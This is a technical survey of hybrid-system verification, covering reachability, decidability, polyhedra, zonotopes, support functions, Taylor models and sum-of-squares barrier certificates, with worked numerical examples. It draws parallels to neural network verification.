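# Symbolic and Numerical Verification of Hybrid Systems, and What Their History Suggests for Neural Network Verification

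## Hybrid systems, neural networks and what it means to verify them

The state of a hybrid system changes continuously, following differential equations, and also jumps between discrete modes. Most computer-controlled machines fit this description, because their physics is continuous and their programs switch between modes. Verifying such a system means proving that no behaviour of its model enters an unsafe state. Researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, using symbolic methods, which manipulate formulas exactly, and numerical methods, which compute with machine numbers and bound the possible error.

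Researchers in neural network verification, a younger field, faced the same choice. Around 2017 they relied mainly on exact solvers, and within a few years most of them had moved to numerical bounds.

### Modes, flows and reachable states

A thermostat is the usual small example. *HyLTL* (2013), a paper on a logic for hybrid systems, includes a version in which the room temperature x obeys x' = −0.2x while the heater is off (x' is the rate of change of x), and the room should stay between 15 and 25 degrees. Suppose that x' = 6 − 0.2x while the heater is on, and the heater turns on when x falls to 18 and off when x rises to 22. The model has two modes, one continuous variable and two jumps. The room takes about one unit of time to cool from 22 to 18 and about two units to warm up again.

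The general form of a hybrid system is the hybrid automaton. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a set of modes with jumps between them. Each mode has its own differential equations and a condition under which the system may remain there. Each jump has a guard, the condition that permits it, and a reset, which gives the variables their new values. The paper's example is a gas burner that heats two water tanks in turn, while the tanks lose heat to the room and exchange heat with each other. If the tanks start at 0 and 50 degrees, the system gradually enters a cycle in which the burner heats one tank, heats the other, switches off briefly and starts again. This cycle is hard to see from the equations alone, even though the system has only two temperatures and three modes.

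The reachable set is the set of all states that the system can enter from a given set of starting states. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, takes the union over every starting state, every moment up to a time horizon and every admissible external disturbance. The disturbances carry no probabilities, so an unlikely one counts as much as a likely one. For the thermostat, started at 20 degrees with the heater off, the reachable set is every temperature from 18 to 22 in both modes. Maler compares this computation with simulation, which follows one starting state and one disturbance up to the time horizon. A reachability computation moves the whole set forward one step at a time, so it covers what would otherwise take infinitely many simulations.

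Exact reachable sets usually cannot be computed, but proving safety does not require them, as *Abstraction of Elementary Hybrid Systems by Variable Transformation* (2014) points out. An overapproximation, which is a computed set that contains the true one, is enough if it lies inside the permitted range. The band from 16 to 24 degrees contains every temperature the thermostat can produce and lies inside that range, so it proves safety. The band from 10 to 30 is also an overapproximation, but it extends beyond the permitted range and so cannot prove safety. In a hybrid system the excess can grow, because a set that is slightly too large may touch a guard that the real system never reaches. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) warns that the computed tree of behaviours can then contain branches that the model cannot follow. A chain of overapproximations over successive time intervals is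 called a flowpipe.

An invariant is a condition that, once true, stays true along every behaviour of the system. For the thermostat, "x is between 18 and 22" is an invariant. If an invariant holds at the start and excludes every unsafe state, the system is safe, and there is no need to compute a reachable set. The literature also uses "invariant" for the condition under which an automaton may remain in a mode. Doyen and colleagues warn against confusing the two, since the second is part of the model and needs no proof.

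### The same problem for a neural network

A neural network f turns an input x into an output f(x) through layers of simple arithmetic. Verifying it means showing that f(x) meets a given condition for every x in a given set. For an image classifier, the set might hold every picture whose pixels each differ only slightly from those of a given photograph, and the condition might be that the label stays the same.

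A network with one input and two hidden units illustrates the choice of verification method. Suppose its output is y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), and we want to know whether y ≤ 0.8 for every x from 0 to 1. An exact method splits the problem into cases. Up to x = 0.5, the subtracted unit is zero, so y = x. Beyond 0.5, both units are active, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Therefore y never exceeds 0.5, and the property holds. But n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

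A numerical method can bound each unit separately instead. One lies between 0 and 1 and the other between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. This bound is correct and takes little computation, but it is too loose to settle the question.

### One system, proved safe twice

One example is the system x' = −x, where x starts anywhere in [0.9, 1.1] and every x ≥ 1.2 is unsafe. The system is safe because every solution decays towards zero. The goal is to prove this without writing down the solution, because most differential equations of practical interest have no solution formula.

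The symbolic proof uses x². Its rate of change is 2x·x' = −2x², which is never positive, so x² can never grow. Since x² ≤ 1.21 at the start, it stays at or below 1.21, while every unsafe state has x² ≥ 1.44. Doyen and colleagues call a condition like x² ≤ 1.21 a differential invariant. The proof checks that the condition holds at the start, that its derivative has the right sign wherever the system can go, and that no unsafe state satisfies it. For polynomial systems, each check is a statement about polynomials that an exact procedure can decide.

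The proof covers all time and explains why the system is safe. It also works for x' = −kx with any unknown k ≥ 0. But a person or a search program had to find the idea of squaring x. The more obvious candidate, x ≤ 1.1, fails the derivative check because the check requires −x ≤ 0 for every x, which is false when x is negative.

The numerical proof uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole intervals and returns an interval that contains every possible result. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot (2016), in *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods*, describe the standard first phase. Guess an interval R that might hold all solutions during a step of length h. While a solution is in R, its rate of change lies in f(R), where f is the right-hand side of the equation. Compute the starting interval plus [0, h]·f(R). If the result lies inside R, a fixed-point theorem guarantees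 that every solution stays in R for the whole step. With h = 0.1 and the guess R = [0.78, 1.1], the calculation is:

[0.9, 1.1] + [0, 0.1] · [−1.1, −0.78] = [0.79, 1.1]

The result lies inside R, so no solution reaches 1.2 before time 0.1. The program then computes an interval for x at time 0.1 and repeats the procedure from there.

The check has narrowed R to [0.79, 1.1], so x falls at a rate between 0.79 and 1.1, and at time 0.1 it must lie in [0.79, 1.021]. The true range is about [0.814, 0.995]. If the program continues in this way, the upper end of the computed range crosses 1.2 in step 22, around time 2.2, even with the tightest R that the rule allows at each step. The largest value that x can really take then is about 0.12, so the alarm is false. Smaller steps only postpone it to about time 2.4, because the calculation still pairs the highest start with the slowest fall, although a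 solution that starts high falls fast. The bounds for the small network above lost precision in the same way, because they treated two units as independent although both depend on x.

This is why Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot add a second phase that tightens the result of the first. One of their formulas, applied here, gives the value at time 0.1 as x − 0.1x plus a correction of 0.005 times some value in R. If the program first collects the terms as 0.9x, the new interval is [0.8139, 0.9955], and the upper end is multiplied by 0.905 at every step. The program reaches time 10 in a hundred steps with no alarm. If it evaluates x and 0.1x separately, the interval gets wider. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP*, get a similar improvement from a bound on how quickly neighbouring solutions separate. For x' = −x, the distance between solutions shrinks in proportion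 to e^(−t), so an interval of half-width 0.1 shrinks to a half-width of about 0.09 in one step. Both improvements depend on algebra done before the arithmetic, so the numerical method is not purely numerical even in this small example.

The numerical proof covers only the steps that the program takes, not all time. For an unbounded horizon, Maler gives a stopping test: halt once all newly computed states lie among those already found. He notes that this is not guaranteed to happen, and it does not happen here because the true set keeps moving closer to zero.

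The method requires little thought from the user, who supplies only the equation, the starting interval and perhaps a step length. The same program can attempt a harder equation without the user needing a new idea. Precise results can still take a lot of computation. Zhang and Yap covered the possible states of a two-variable Volterra system at time 2, starting from a box of half-width 0.1, with an excess of at most 0.01. This took 1,024 boxes and about seven seconds in their fastest configuration.

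### Sound, complete, numerically sound

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. The false alarm at step 22 does not violate soundness, as long as the program reports "unknown" and not "unsafe". In *Techniques and Tools for Hybrid Systems Reachability Analysis*, Schupp, Nellen and Ábrahám (2017) accordingly give a verification engine three answers: satisfied, violated and unknown.

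Exact reasoning does not by itself guarantee soundness. For example, it is unsound to prove a differential invariant by checking the derivative only at states where the condition already holds. Doyen and colleagues give the counterexample x' = 1 with the condition x² ≤ 0, which is true only at x = 0. The derivative of x² is 2x, which is zero there, so the check succeeds, but the system leaves zero at once. They report that early proposals for related methods contained this mistake, which does not involve rounding.

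A verifier is complete if it can settle every instance of a stated class, given enough time. Differential invariants alone are sound but incomplete. If x' = −x and x starts positive, x stays positive, but the rule cannot show it directly because the derivative check requires −x > 0. A known remedy is to add an artificial variable y, with y' = y/2 and a starting value that makes x·y² = 1. The derivative of x·y² is zero, so the product remains 1 and x can never reach zero.

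Zhang and Yap use "complete" slightly differently, to describe an algorithm that always halts with an answer of the requested precision. They write that most validated solvers for differential equations are only partially correct, meaning that the output is right if the program halts.

No method can be both sound and complete for hybrid systems in general, so builders of general tools have to give up completeness or restrict the class of systems they handle. Doyen and colleagues cite proofs that safety is undecidable even when every variable is a clock that the automaton can pause and restart. By contrast, if a neural network consists of units like max(0, x), and linear inequalities describe both the input set and the output condition, the problem breaks into finitely many linear cases, which an exact solver can in principle work through. Completeness is therefore a realistic aim for at least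 some neural network verifiers.

Numerical soundness is stricter than soundness on paper because the verdict must be correct despite the verifier's own rounding errors. Computers usually work in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds each result to fit. The common 64-bit format holds roughly 16 decimal digits, but it stores numbers in binary, so it cannot exactly represent 0.1, the step length used above.

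Suppose a program stores numbers to three digits. The largest possible value of x at time 0.1 is 1.1·e^(−0.1) = 0.99532..., which ordinary rounding stores as 0.995. If the unsafe set begins at 0.9952, the program reports the system safe at that moment, although an unsafe state is reachable. Outward rounding prevents this error by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. It stores 0.996, so the interval contains the true value and the program no longer reports the system safe. The interval becomes slightly wider after each operation. HSolver, an early verification tool for hybrid systems, uses fast machine arithmetic but rounds soundly, so round-off errors cannot corrupt its results, according to Doyen and colleagues.

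The errors discussed so far occur in the verifier. A neural network also makes rounding errors when it runs, so deployed soundness further requires the verdict to hold for the network on its actual hardware.

### What the comparison is meant to settle

Does the history of hybrid systems verification predict how neural network verification will treat soundness, and whether its tools will converge? We can judge a field's treatment of soundness by whether its tool builders account for rounding errors and provide evidence that a separate program can check. These practices are a better guide than a written definition, because outward rounding and checkable proofs require extra running time and programming effort.

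Convergence could mean that one kind of tool displaces the others, or that different kinds adopt each other's techniques. Schupp and colleagues (2017) listed twenty hybrid-system tools and sorted them by method into rigorous simulation, theorem proving, logical constraint solving and flowpipe construction. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) had already argued for combining techniques. Its tool, dReach, translates a safety question into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which calls a numerical package to enclose the solutions of the differential equations. On one three-variable system, dReach failed to finish in reasonable time because the package's enclosures grew too large, while the flowpipe tool Flow* handled the system efficiently. Gao and colleagues replied that their framework could replace the package with any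 reachable-set tool, and that practical tools might combine the advantages of both approaches.

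## 1995–2013: from exact polyhedra to numerical reachable sets

In 1995, researchers at Berkeley and Cornell identified a class of hybrid automata for which an algorithm can always decide safety. That year a new tool, HyTech, began to compute reachable sets exactly. *A User Guide to HyTech* (Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi) describes the version released that August. By 2013 most new tools for systems with differential equations computed enclosures of these sets instead. Their builders variously gave up exactness, guaranteed termination, analysis over unbounded time and protection against rounding errors, though no single tool lacked all four.

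### What an algorithm can decide

In a rectangular automaton, each variable changes at a rate between two constants, which depend only on the current mode. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998), the journal version of the 1995 result, gives the example of a water tank. The water level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 centimetres per second with it in the other. The rate may vary freely within each range.

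They proved that reachability is decidable under two restrictions. No condition may compare one variable with another, and whenever a variable's band of rates changes, the jump must give that variable a new value from a fixed interval. Automata that obey the second restriction are called "initialized". The water tank qualifies if the valve always turns at known levels. If it turns at exactly 10 centimetres, for example, the jump can assign the value 10 again, which changes nothing physically. But if an operator may turn the valve at any level, the band changes while the water level keeps whatever value it had, so the automaton is not initialized.

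The proof replaces each variable with two new ones, which track its lowest and highest possible values. Each new variable changes at a constant rate within a mode, and rescaling turns it into a clock, a variable that always runs at rate 1. For n variables, this gives an automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, and an algorithm for automata with only clocks already existed. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows polynomially with the size of the automaton, but the running time of all known algorithms can grow exponentially.

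Slight extensions make reachability undecidable. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that the automaton can pause and restart, to ordinary clocks is enough. In the proof, the automaton simulates a machine with two counters, because no algorithm can decide whether such a machine ever halts. A clock value of 2^(1−u) represents the count u, so the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Subtracting one from the count means doubling the clock value, which the stopwatch makes possible. To add one, the automaton guesses half the value and checks the guess by doubling it. The clock values that represent counts all lie between 0 and 2, so bounding the variables does not restore decidability. Reachability also becomes undecidable if the automaton can compare variables and one of them runs at a constant rate other than 1.

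Reachability analysis can also be limited to behaviour of bounded length. *Old-established methods in a new look* (Schupp and Ábrahám, 2018) lists this bounded problem as decidable for all rectangular automata, initialized or not, but still undecidable for automata whose modes follow linear differential equations.

### HyTech's exact polyhedra

HyTech accepted a larger class of models, called linear hybrid automata. Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi explain in *HyTech* that the variables' rates of change in each mode must satisfy linear inequalities, such as 2 ≤ x' ≤ 4, that do not involve the variables themselves. Control engineers would call x' = −x linear, but HyTech could not take it as input because the rate depends on x.

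HyTech stored sets of states as polyhedra, regions defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Since the permitted rates do not depend on the state, the system can reach along a straight line any point it can reach along a curve. The states it can enter by waiting therefore form another polyhedron. HyTech computed this polyhedron by extending the current one in every permitted direction and removing the states in which the automaton is not allowed to stay in the mode. For a jump, it intersected the polyhedron with the guard and applied the reset. It repeated these operations until no new states appeared.

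The paper's example is a thermostat that keeps the temperature x between 1 and 3 degrees. The equations are x' = −x + 5 with the heater on and x' = −x with it off, so Henzinger and colleagues first had to replace them with constant bounds on x'. When x is between 1 and 3, x' is between 2 and 4 with the heater on and between −3 and −1 with it off. If the heater is on and x starts at 2, then after z minutes x is between 2 + 2z and 2 + 4z, and the heater switches off at 3 degrees after a quarter to half a minute. After 73 iterations, HyTech had computed every reachable state for the first hour and proved that the heater runs for less than 40 minutes of it.

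HyTech could also compute the best bound for this model, 36 minutes. Splitting the heating mode at 2 degrees narrowed the bands and lowered the bound to 33⅓ minutes. The original equations are easy to solve by hand and give a heater running time of about 23.3 minutes. HyTech computed with exact fractions, so the excess comes entirely from the bands and not from rounding. The bands were necessary only because the exact method could not handle the original equations.

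Exact answers were valuable when the model suited the tool. In one example, a controller with an imprecise clock lowers the gate at a railroad crossing. HyTech computed that the train must be more than 287 7/9 metres away when it triggers the controller. We can check this by hand. The clock counts to 5 at a rate of at least 0.9, the train covers at most 50 metres per unit of time, and the gate must be down before the train is within 10 metres, so the bound is 50 × 5/0.9 + 10 metres.

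Exact polyhedra were harder to use on larger models. A program can describe a polyhedron by its inequalities or by its corners. Intersection is easy with inequalities and hard with corners. Schupp and colleagues list Minkowski sums, which add every point of one set to every point of another, as easy with corners and hard with inequalities. Reachability needs both operations, so a tool has to convert between the two descriptions. A cube in 20 dimensions has 40 inequalities but 1,048,576 corners. Frehse, Giacobbe and Zaffanella, in *Symbolic Analysis of Linear Hybrid Automata*, state that conversion is exponential in the size of the description in the worst case.

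Exact sets can also prevent a search from finishing. Suppose x starts at 1 and each jump halves it. The reachable values are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so an exact search never finishes listing them, although the interval from 0 to 1 contains them all. The coefficients also become too large for the fixed-size integers that HyTech used. After k jumps the program must store the condition 2ᵏ·x = 1, which overflows even a signed 64-bit integer at the sixty-third jump. A model with many interacting fractions can overflow much sooner.

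HyTech's developers were not very concerned about guaranteeing termination, arguing that if a run exhausts the available memory, it is of little value to know that it would have finished with more. *Some lessons from the HYTECH experience* (Henzinger, Preussig and Wong-Toi, 2001) reviewed three case studies, described the tool's limitations and evaluated extensions intended to address them.

### Whether noise removes the obstacle

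The undecidability proof with the stopwatch depends on perfect precision. A clock error of 0.001 would hide the difference between a count of 12 and a count of 13. Real systems always have some noise, and Fränzle argued in *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999) that this makes undecidability largely irrelevant in practice. He gave a procedure for linear and polynomial hybrid systems that can fail only when safety depends on the complete absence of noise.

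In the simplest case, the state stays in a bounded region and noise can shift it by up to ε at every step. Each time the search reaches a new state, it also adds every state within ε of it. A bounded region has room for only finitely many such additions, so the search must stop. If it has found no unsafe state, the noiseless system is also safe. If it has found one, the program halves ε and tries again, while a separate search looks for violations that occur without noise. For example, suppose a thermostat lets the temperature rise to 22 degrees but no higher. If temperatures of 22.5 and above are unsafe, some small ε yields a proof. If every temperature above 22 is unsafe, the thermostat is still safe, but any amount of noise can push the temperature past 22, so the procedure runs forever.

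In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Raskin (2000) showed that reachability for rectangular automata remains undecidable even when the model is slightly blurred, which some researchers had hoped would make it decidable. In their model, an automaton cannot accept a single trajectory, only a tube of neighbouring ones, so they rebuilt the counter-machine proof to encode each computation in a whole tube. The tube must have positive width, but that width is not fixed in advance. They note that discretization, which does fix the precision in advance, often restores decidability. *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* cites Anuj Puri's proof that reachability remains decidable under infinitesimal perturbations for timed automata, which have only clocks.

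Fränzle's result is consistent with this, because his procedure is not guaranteed to halt on every input. Its weakness is that a user cannot tell whether a running proof attempt will ever finish. But the result gave tool builders a good reason to approximate. If a system is safe by some margin, a precise enough overapproximation can still prove it safe, so giving up exact sets loses only the systems that are safe without a margin. Gao and colleagues later relied on a similar tolerance in the solver behind dReach.

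### Two successors to HyTech

*Beyond HyTech* (Henzinger, Horowitz and colleagues, 2000) replaced the exact polyhedra with interval numerical methods. Its program enclosed the solutions of the actual differential equations within each mode, so users no longer had to replace the equations with bands by hand. The results were no longer exact. The program stored each piece of the flowpipe as a box, which loses every relation between variables. If x and y both range from 0 to 1 but are always equal, the box still contains the point where x is 0 and y is 1. The program also treated jumps in a simple way.

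Goran Frehse's PHAVer, from 2005, kept the polyhedra and the exact arithmetic, but eliminated overflow by using a library that supports integers of any size. It also accepted linear differential equations, which it handled by dividing the state space into cells during the search and computing bounds on the rates of change in each cell. In *Revisiting Polyhedral Analysis*, Becchi and Zaffanella list the remaining problems that PHAVer's heuristics address: expensive polyhedral operations, accuracy lost by using convex sets, and slow convergence, particularly when exact arithmetic is combined with a finely divided state space.

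One of PHAVer's remedies was to limit the number of bits in each coefficient. In the halving example, suppose the tool merges all the reachable values into one interval. After k jumps, the interval runs from 2^(−k) to 1, and its lower bound is written as 2ᵏ·x ≥ 1. With eight bits, the largest coefficient is 255, so the bound after the eighth jump, 256x ≥ 1, doesn't fit. The tightest weaker inequality that does is x ≥ 0, so PHAVer uses that instead. The interval now runs from 0 to 1, and halving it produces no new values, so the search stops, whereas with exact arithmetic it would run forever. The rounding loses some precision, but it is always outwards, so the result remains sound.

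Frehse tested PHAVer on a tunnel diode circuit and on a navigation benchmark, in which an object with two position and two velocity variables moves across a grid. Frehse and colleagues later measured how much simplification reduces computation on a robot controller with 13 variables and 1,024 modes. A descendant of PHAVer computed the exact reachable set in 10.3 seconds and stored 5,506 polyhedra. Merging the polyhedra in each mode into one slightly larger polyhedron reduced this to 0.7 seconds and 78 polyhedra. The resulting set reached 78 modes instead of 67, but was still precise enough to prove the property. In 2017, the SpaceEx version of PHAVer had solved only the smaller variant with 9 variables.

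### Flowpipes for linear differential equations

Bands of constant rates only crudely approximate an equation such as x' = −x. The numerical tools that followed worked directly with equations of the form x' = Ax + u, where x is a list of n variables, A is a fixed matrix and u is a disturbance from a bounded set. Without the disturbance, multiplying any state by the matrix e^(Aδ) gives the state a time δ later, so a program can move a whole set forward with one matrix.

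Schupp and colleagues describe the procedure for a starting set X₀:

1. Compute e^(Aδ)X₀, the states at time δ without disturbance.
2. Take the convex hull of X₀ and e^(Aδ)X₀, the smallest convex set that contains both.
3. Enlarge the result, because trajectories may curve outside the hull and the disturbance may push them further. The enlarged set P₀ covers every state between time 0 and time δ.
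4. Obtain each later segment from the previous one: Pᵢ₊₁ = e^(Aδ)Pᵢ ⊕ B. The set B covers the effect of the disturbance during one step, and ⊕ is the Minkowski sum.

For x' = −x, with x starting between 0.9 and 1.1 and time steps of 0.1, P₀ is about [0.814, 1.1], and each later segment is about 0.905 times the one before. The upper end falls at every step, so the false alarm that plain interval arithmetic raised around time 2.2 does not occur.

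The enlargement depends on the step length δ. In *Reachability of Hybrid Systems in Space-Time*, Frehse gives the formula (e^(aδ) − 1 − aδ)/a for the margin that covers a varying disturbance of size 1, where a measures the size of A. If a is 1, the margin per step is about 0.0052 for δ = 0.1 and 0.00005 for δ = 0.01. The second margin is about a hundred times smaller, but the shorter step requires ten times as many steps, so the total error shrinks roughly tenfold. This error comes from the method and would remain even with exact arithmetic.

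Unlike HyTech's search, the procedure covers unbounded time only if the trajectories leave the mode or the tool detects that new segments lie inside earlier ones. Otherwise the user has to set a time limit.

### The wrapping effect

The sets Pᵢ in the recurrence can be stored in different ways. Exact polyhedra are a poor choice, because the repeated Minkowski sums can make the number of inequalities grow exponentially. Boxes need little computation, but they lose precision quickly.

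Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step, and the starting set is a square of width 1 with its sides parallel to the axes. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it has width √2, about 1.41. A program that keeps only this box and rotates it at the next step gets a box of width 2. The width grows by a factor of √2 at each step and reaches 16 after eight steps, when the true set has made a full turn and is again the original square of width 1. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and Frehse and colleagues illustrate it with a rotating ellipse.

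Shorter steps make the widening worse. Sixteen steps of 22.5 degrees widen the box by a factor of about 72 over one turn, and the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps shrink. More accurate arithmetic does not help either, because rounding in the 64-bit format contributes an error of perhaps 10⁻¹⁵ over the eight steps, while the boxes contribute an excess width of 15. In examples like this one, almost all the lost precision comes from the shape of the sets, which explains why researchers in the 2000s spent much more effort on set representations than on rounding.

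### Zonotopes and support functions

In 2005 Antoine Girard proposed storing the sets as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and vectors g₁, ..., gₘ, called generators, and contains every point c + α₁g₁ + ... + αₘgₘ with each α between −1 and 1. The square above has its centre at zero and the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). To rotate it, the program rotates the two generators. After one step they are about (0.354, 0.354) and (−0.354, 0.354), which describes the tilted square exactly. The square stays the same size throughout, and after eight steps the generators are back where they started.

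Minkowski sums are just as easy, because the program adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators. A box in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners but only 100 generators, so zonotopes made it feasible to analyse linear systems of that size. However, if the disturbance set B is a box in n dimensions, each step adds n generators, and the program eventually has to replace many short generators with a few that enclose them. This brings back a little wrapping, but only in the small part of the set that those generators describe.

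Jumps are harder to handle because the program has to intersect the flowpipe with the guard, and the result may not be a zonotope. For example, a guard that cuts a square along its diagonal leaves a triangle, which lacks the central symmetry that every zonotope has. The program must then enclose the triangle in a larger zonotope, and the excess enters the next mode. Ellipsoids, another compact representation, are worse according to Frehse, because even their Minkowski sums and convex hulls are generally not ellipsoids.

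Colas Le Guernic and Girard avoided storing the set at all. The support function of a set X takes a direction ℓ and returns the largest value of ℓ·x over all points x in X. It shows how far the set extends in that direction. For the square of width 1, the value is 0.5 in the direction (1, 0) and 1 in the direction (1, 1). The operations in the flowpipe recurrence become simple calculations:

- After a matrix M has moved the set, its support function in direction ℓ equals that of the original set in direction Mᵀℓ, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M.
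- For a Minkowski sum, the program adds the two values.
- For a convex hull of two sets, it takes the larger value.

The first rule lets the program rotate the direction backwards instead of moving the starting set. To find how far the rotating square extends to the right after three steps, the program turns the direction (1, 0) back by 135 degrees and measures how far the original square extends in that direction. The answer, 0.707, is exact. After four steps it is 0.5. The program computes each answer from the starting set, not from the previous box, so errors don't accumulate.

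SpaceEx, which Frehse and several colleagues released in 2011, combined support functions with polyhedra and handled linear hybrid dynamics with more than 100 variables. For each direction, the work grows in proportion to the number of steps and to n², where n is the number of variables. The result is an outer polyhedron whose faces are perpendicular to the chosen directions. Frehse notes that approximating the whole set to within distance ε can require on the order of 1/ε^(n−1) directions, which is impractical for 100 variables. Many safety questions need far fewer directions. If the unsafe states are those with a·x ≥ b, the program evaluates the support function only in direction a and compares the result with b.

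Intersections are again difficult, because each one requires solving an optimization problem. Checking whether one set contains another is also difficult, because in principle it involves infinitely many directions. Frehse therefore switches to polyhedra for both operations. The containment test determines when the search can stop. SpaceEx could still complete such searches and thus prove safety for unbounded time, but it was not guaranteed to.

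SpaceEx also gave up the numerical soundness that HyTech and PHAVer had guaranteed. It evaluated support functions in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and did not enclose the rounding errors, so its results were guaranteed to be overapproximations only in exact arithmetic. Frehse's 2015 algorithm allows for such errors in principle, because it works with upper and lower bounds on each value of the support function. He names rounding as one reason why the exact value is unavailable. SpaceEx nevertheless became a reference point for the field. In a 2026 paper, Battista, Tonetta and Zampedri still call its input format standard and extend it for their own tool.

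### Taylor models and Flow*

The methods in the last three subsections all depend on the matrix e^(Aδ), which exists only for linear equations. For nonlinear ones, Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed Taylor models in the 1990s. A Taylor model is a polynomial p and a remainder interval I. It encloses a function if the function's value always lies in p + I. The polynomial depends on the starting state and on time, so it preserves the relations between variables that boxes lose. Xin Chen, Erika Ábrahám and Sriram Sankaranarayanan extended the method to hybrid systems and released the tool Flow* in 2013.

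The equation x' = −x² shows how a step works. Let the starting value x₀ lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and let the step length be 0.1.

The program first computes a polynomial that approximates the solution, such as p = x₀ − x₀²t. It then guesses a remainder interval, say I = [−0.005, 0.02], and has to prove that every true solution lies in p + I during the step.

For this it uses Picard iteration, which inserts a candidate solution into the right-hand side of the equation, integrates over time and adds the starting value. A true solution comes out unchanged. Inserting p + I gives

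x₀ − x₀²t + x₀³t² − x₀⁴t³/3 − (the integral of 2pI + I²).

The first two terms are p again, and the program puts the rest into a new remainder. The term x₀³t² is at most 0.01331, the next is between −0.00049 and 0, and the integral, with its minus sign, contributes between −0.00444 and 0.0011. The new remainder is therefore about [−0.00493, 0.01441]. This lies inside the guess, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solutions lie in p plus the new remainder. If the program had guessed [−0.001, 0.02], the check would have failed, and the program would have had to enlarge the guess or shorten the step.

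At time 0.1 the model gives x₀ − 0.1x₀² plus the remainder, a range of about [0.814, 0.994], compared with a true range of about [0.826, 0.991]. A higher degree tightens the result because the polynomial can then include the term x₀³t², which is otherwise bounded in the remainder.

The check resembles the one Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot describe for plain intervals, except that the interval here has to contain only the error of the polynomial, not the whole set of solutions. Wrapping therefore affects only a small part of the set, though the remainders still accumulate over many steps and can eventually make the enclosure useless.

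Flow* also computed with intervals and rounded their ends outwards, so the remainder covered rounding errors as well as the terms that the polynomial left out. It handled harder equations than SpaceEx, yet it provided the numerical soundness that SpaceEx had dropped two years earlier. The reason is partly technical. A Taylor model already has an interval for errors, which can include rounding errors, whereas an evaluated support function is a single number.

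The main drawback is the size of the polynomials. A polynomial of degree 4 in ten starting values and time has up to 1,365 coefficients, and the program needs one such polynomial for each variable. With 100 starting values, the maximum rises to about 4.8 million. Flow* therefore handled nonlinear systems with roughly ten variables or fewer, while SpaceEx handled linear systems with more than 100.

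Guards are difficult to handle here too, because the intersection of a Taylor model with a guard is generally not a Taylor model. Frehse also considers these curved, nonconvex sets less suitable for testing whether one set contains another. Flow* therefore required the user to set a time limit and a maximum number of jumps, and its proofs apply only within those limits.

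## From 2000: sum-of-squares certificates and how rounding invalidates them

Around 2000, researchers began to develop a numerical method that searches for a single function whose existence proves that the system is safe forever. Unlike Flow*, the method doesn't need reachable sets or a time limit. But the search runs in floating-point arithmetic, so the function it returns may not be a valid proof because of rounding errors.

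### Barrier certificates

Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced this kind of function, the barrier certificate, in 2004. Panja and Platzer (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, state three conditions on a function B for a system x' = f(x):

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
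- B' ≤ λB at every state, where B' is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory and λ is a fixed number.

The third condition ensures that B never exceeds e^(λt) times its starting value. The starting value is at most zero, so B stays at or below zero and the system cannot enter an unsafe state. If λ is 0, the condition means that B cannot increase. A hybrid system can have a separate B for each mode, as long as no jump leads from a state where B is at or below zero to one where it is positive.

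In the earlier example, x' = −x, x starts between 0.9 and 1.1, and every x ≥ 1.2 is unsafe. The function B = x² − 1.3 is at most −0.09 at the start and at least 0.14 in the unsafe set, and its rate of change is −2x². This is the earlier symbolic proof with a threshold for x² chosen between 1.21 and 1.44, but a numerical solver can now search for B.

Because the method avoids computing reachable sets, it can also handle nonlinear equations and uncertain parameters directly, according to *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. For systems with random disturbances, the same paper derives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, by Prajna and Rantzer, derives a converse, in which safety implies that a certificate exists. But that certificate may not be a low-degree polynomial,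 and the search described next can find only low-degree polynomials.

### From squares to a semidefinite program

If f and B are polynomials, each condition requires a polynomial to be nonnegative on a region. Quantifier elimination can decide such questions exactly, but the running time of the usual algorithm grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. In his 2000 thesis, Pablo Parrilo proposed the easier test of trying to write the polynomial as a sum of squares (SOS), which can never be negative.

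To find the squares, list some monomials in a vector z and look for a symmetric matrix Q such that p = zᵀQz. If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v, then p is a sum of squares. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, use the example p = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ with z = (x², y², xy). Comparing coefficients fixes every entry of Q except for one free number t:

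| | x² | y² | xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | −t | 1 |
| y² | −t | 5 | 0 |
| xy | 1 | 0 | 2t − 1 |

The matrix is positive semidefinite for t between about 0.77 and 3. Choosing t = 2 gives

p = 2(x² − y² + xy/2)² + 3(y² + xy/3)² + (13/6)(xy)².

The problem of finding a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy linear equations is a semidefinite program (SDP). SDPs are convex, and efficient solvers exist for them.

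The coefficients of p may be unknown, as long as they enter the equations linearly. A solver can therefore look for B and the squares at the same time. The user has to fix λ beforehand, because otherwise λB would be a product of two unknowns.

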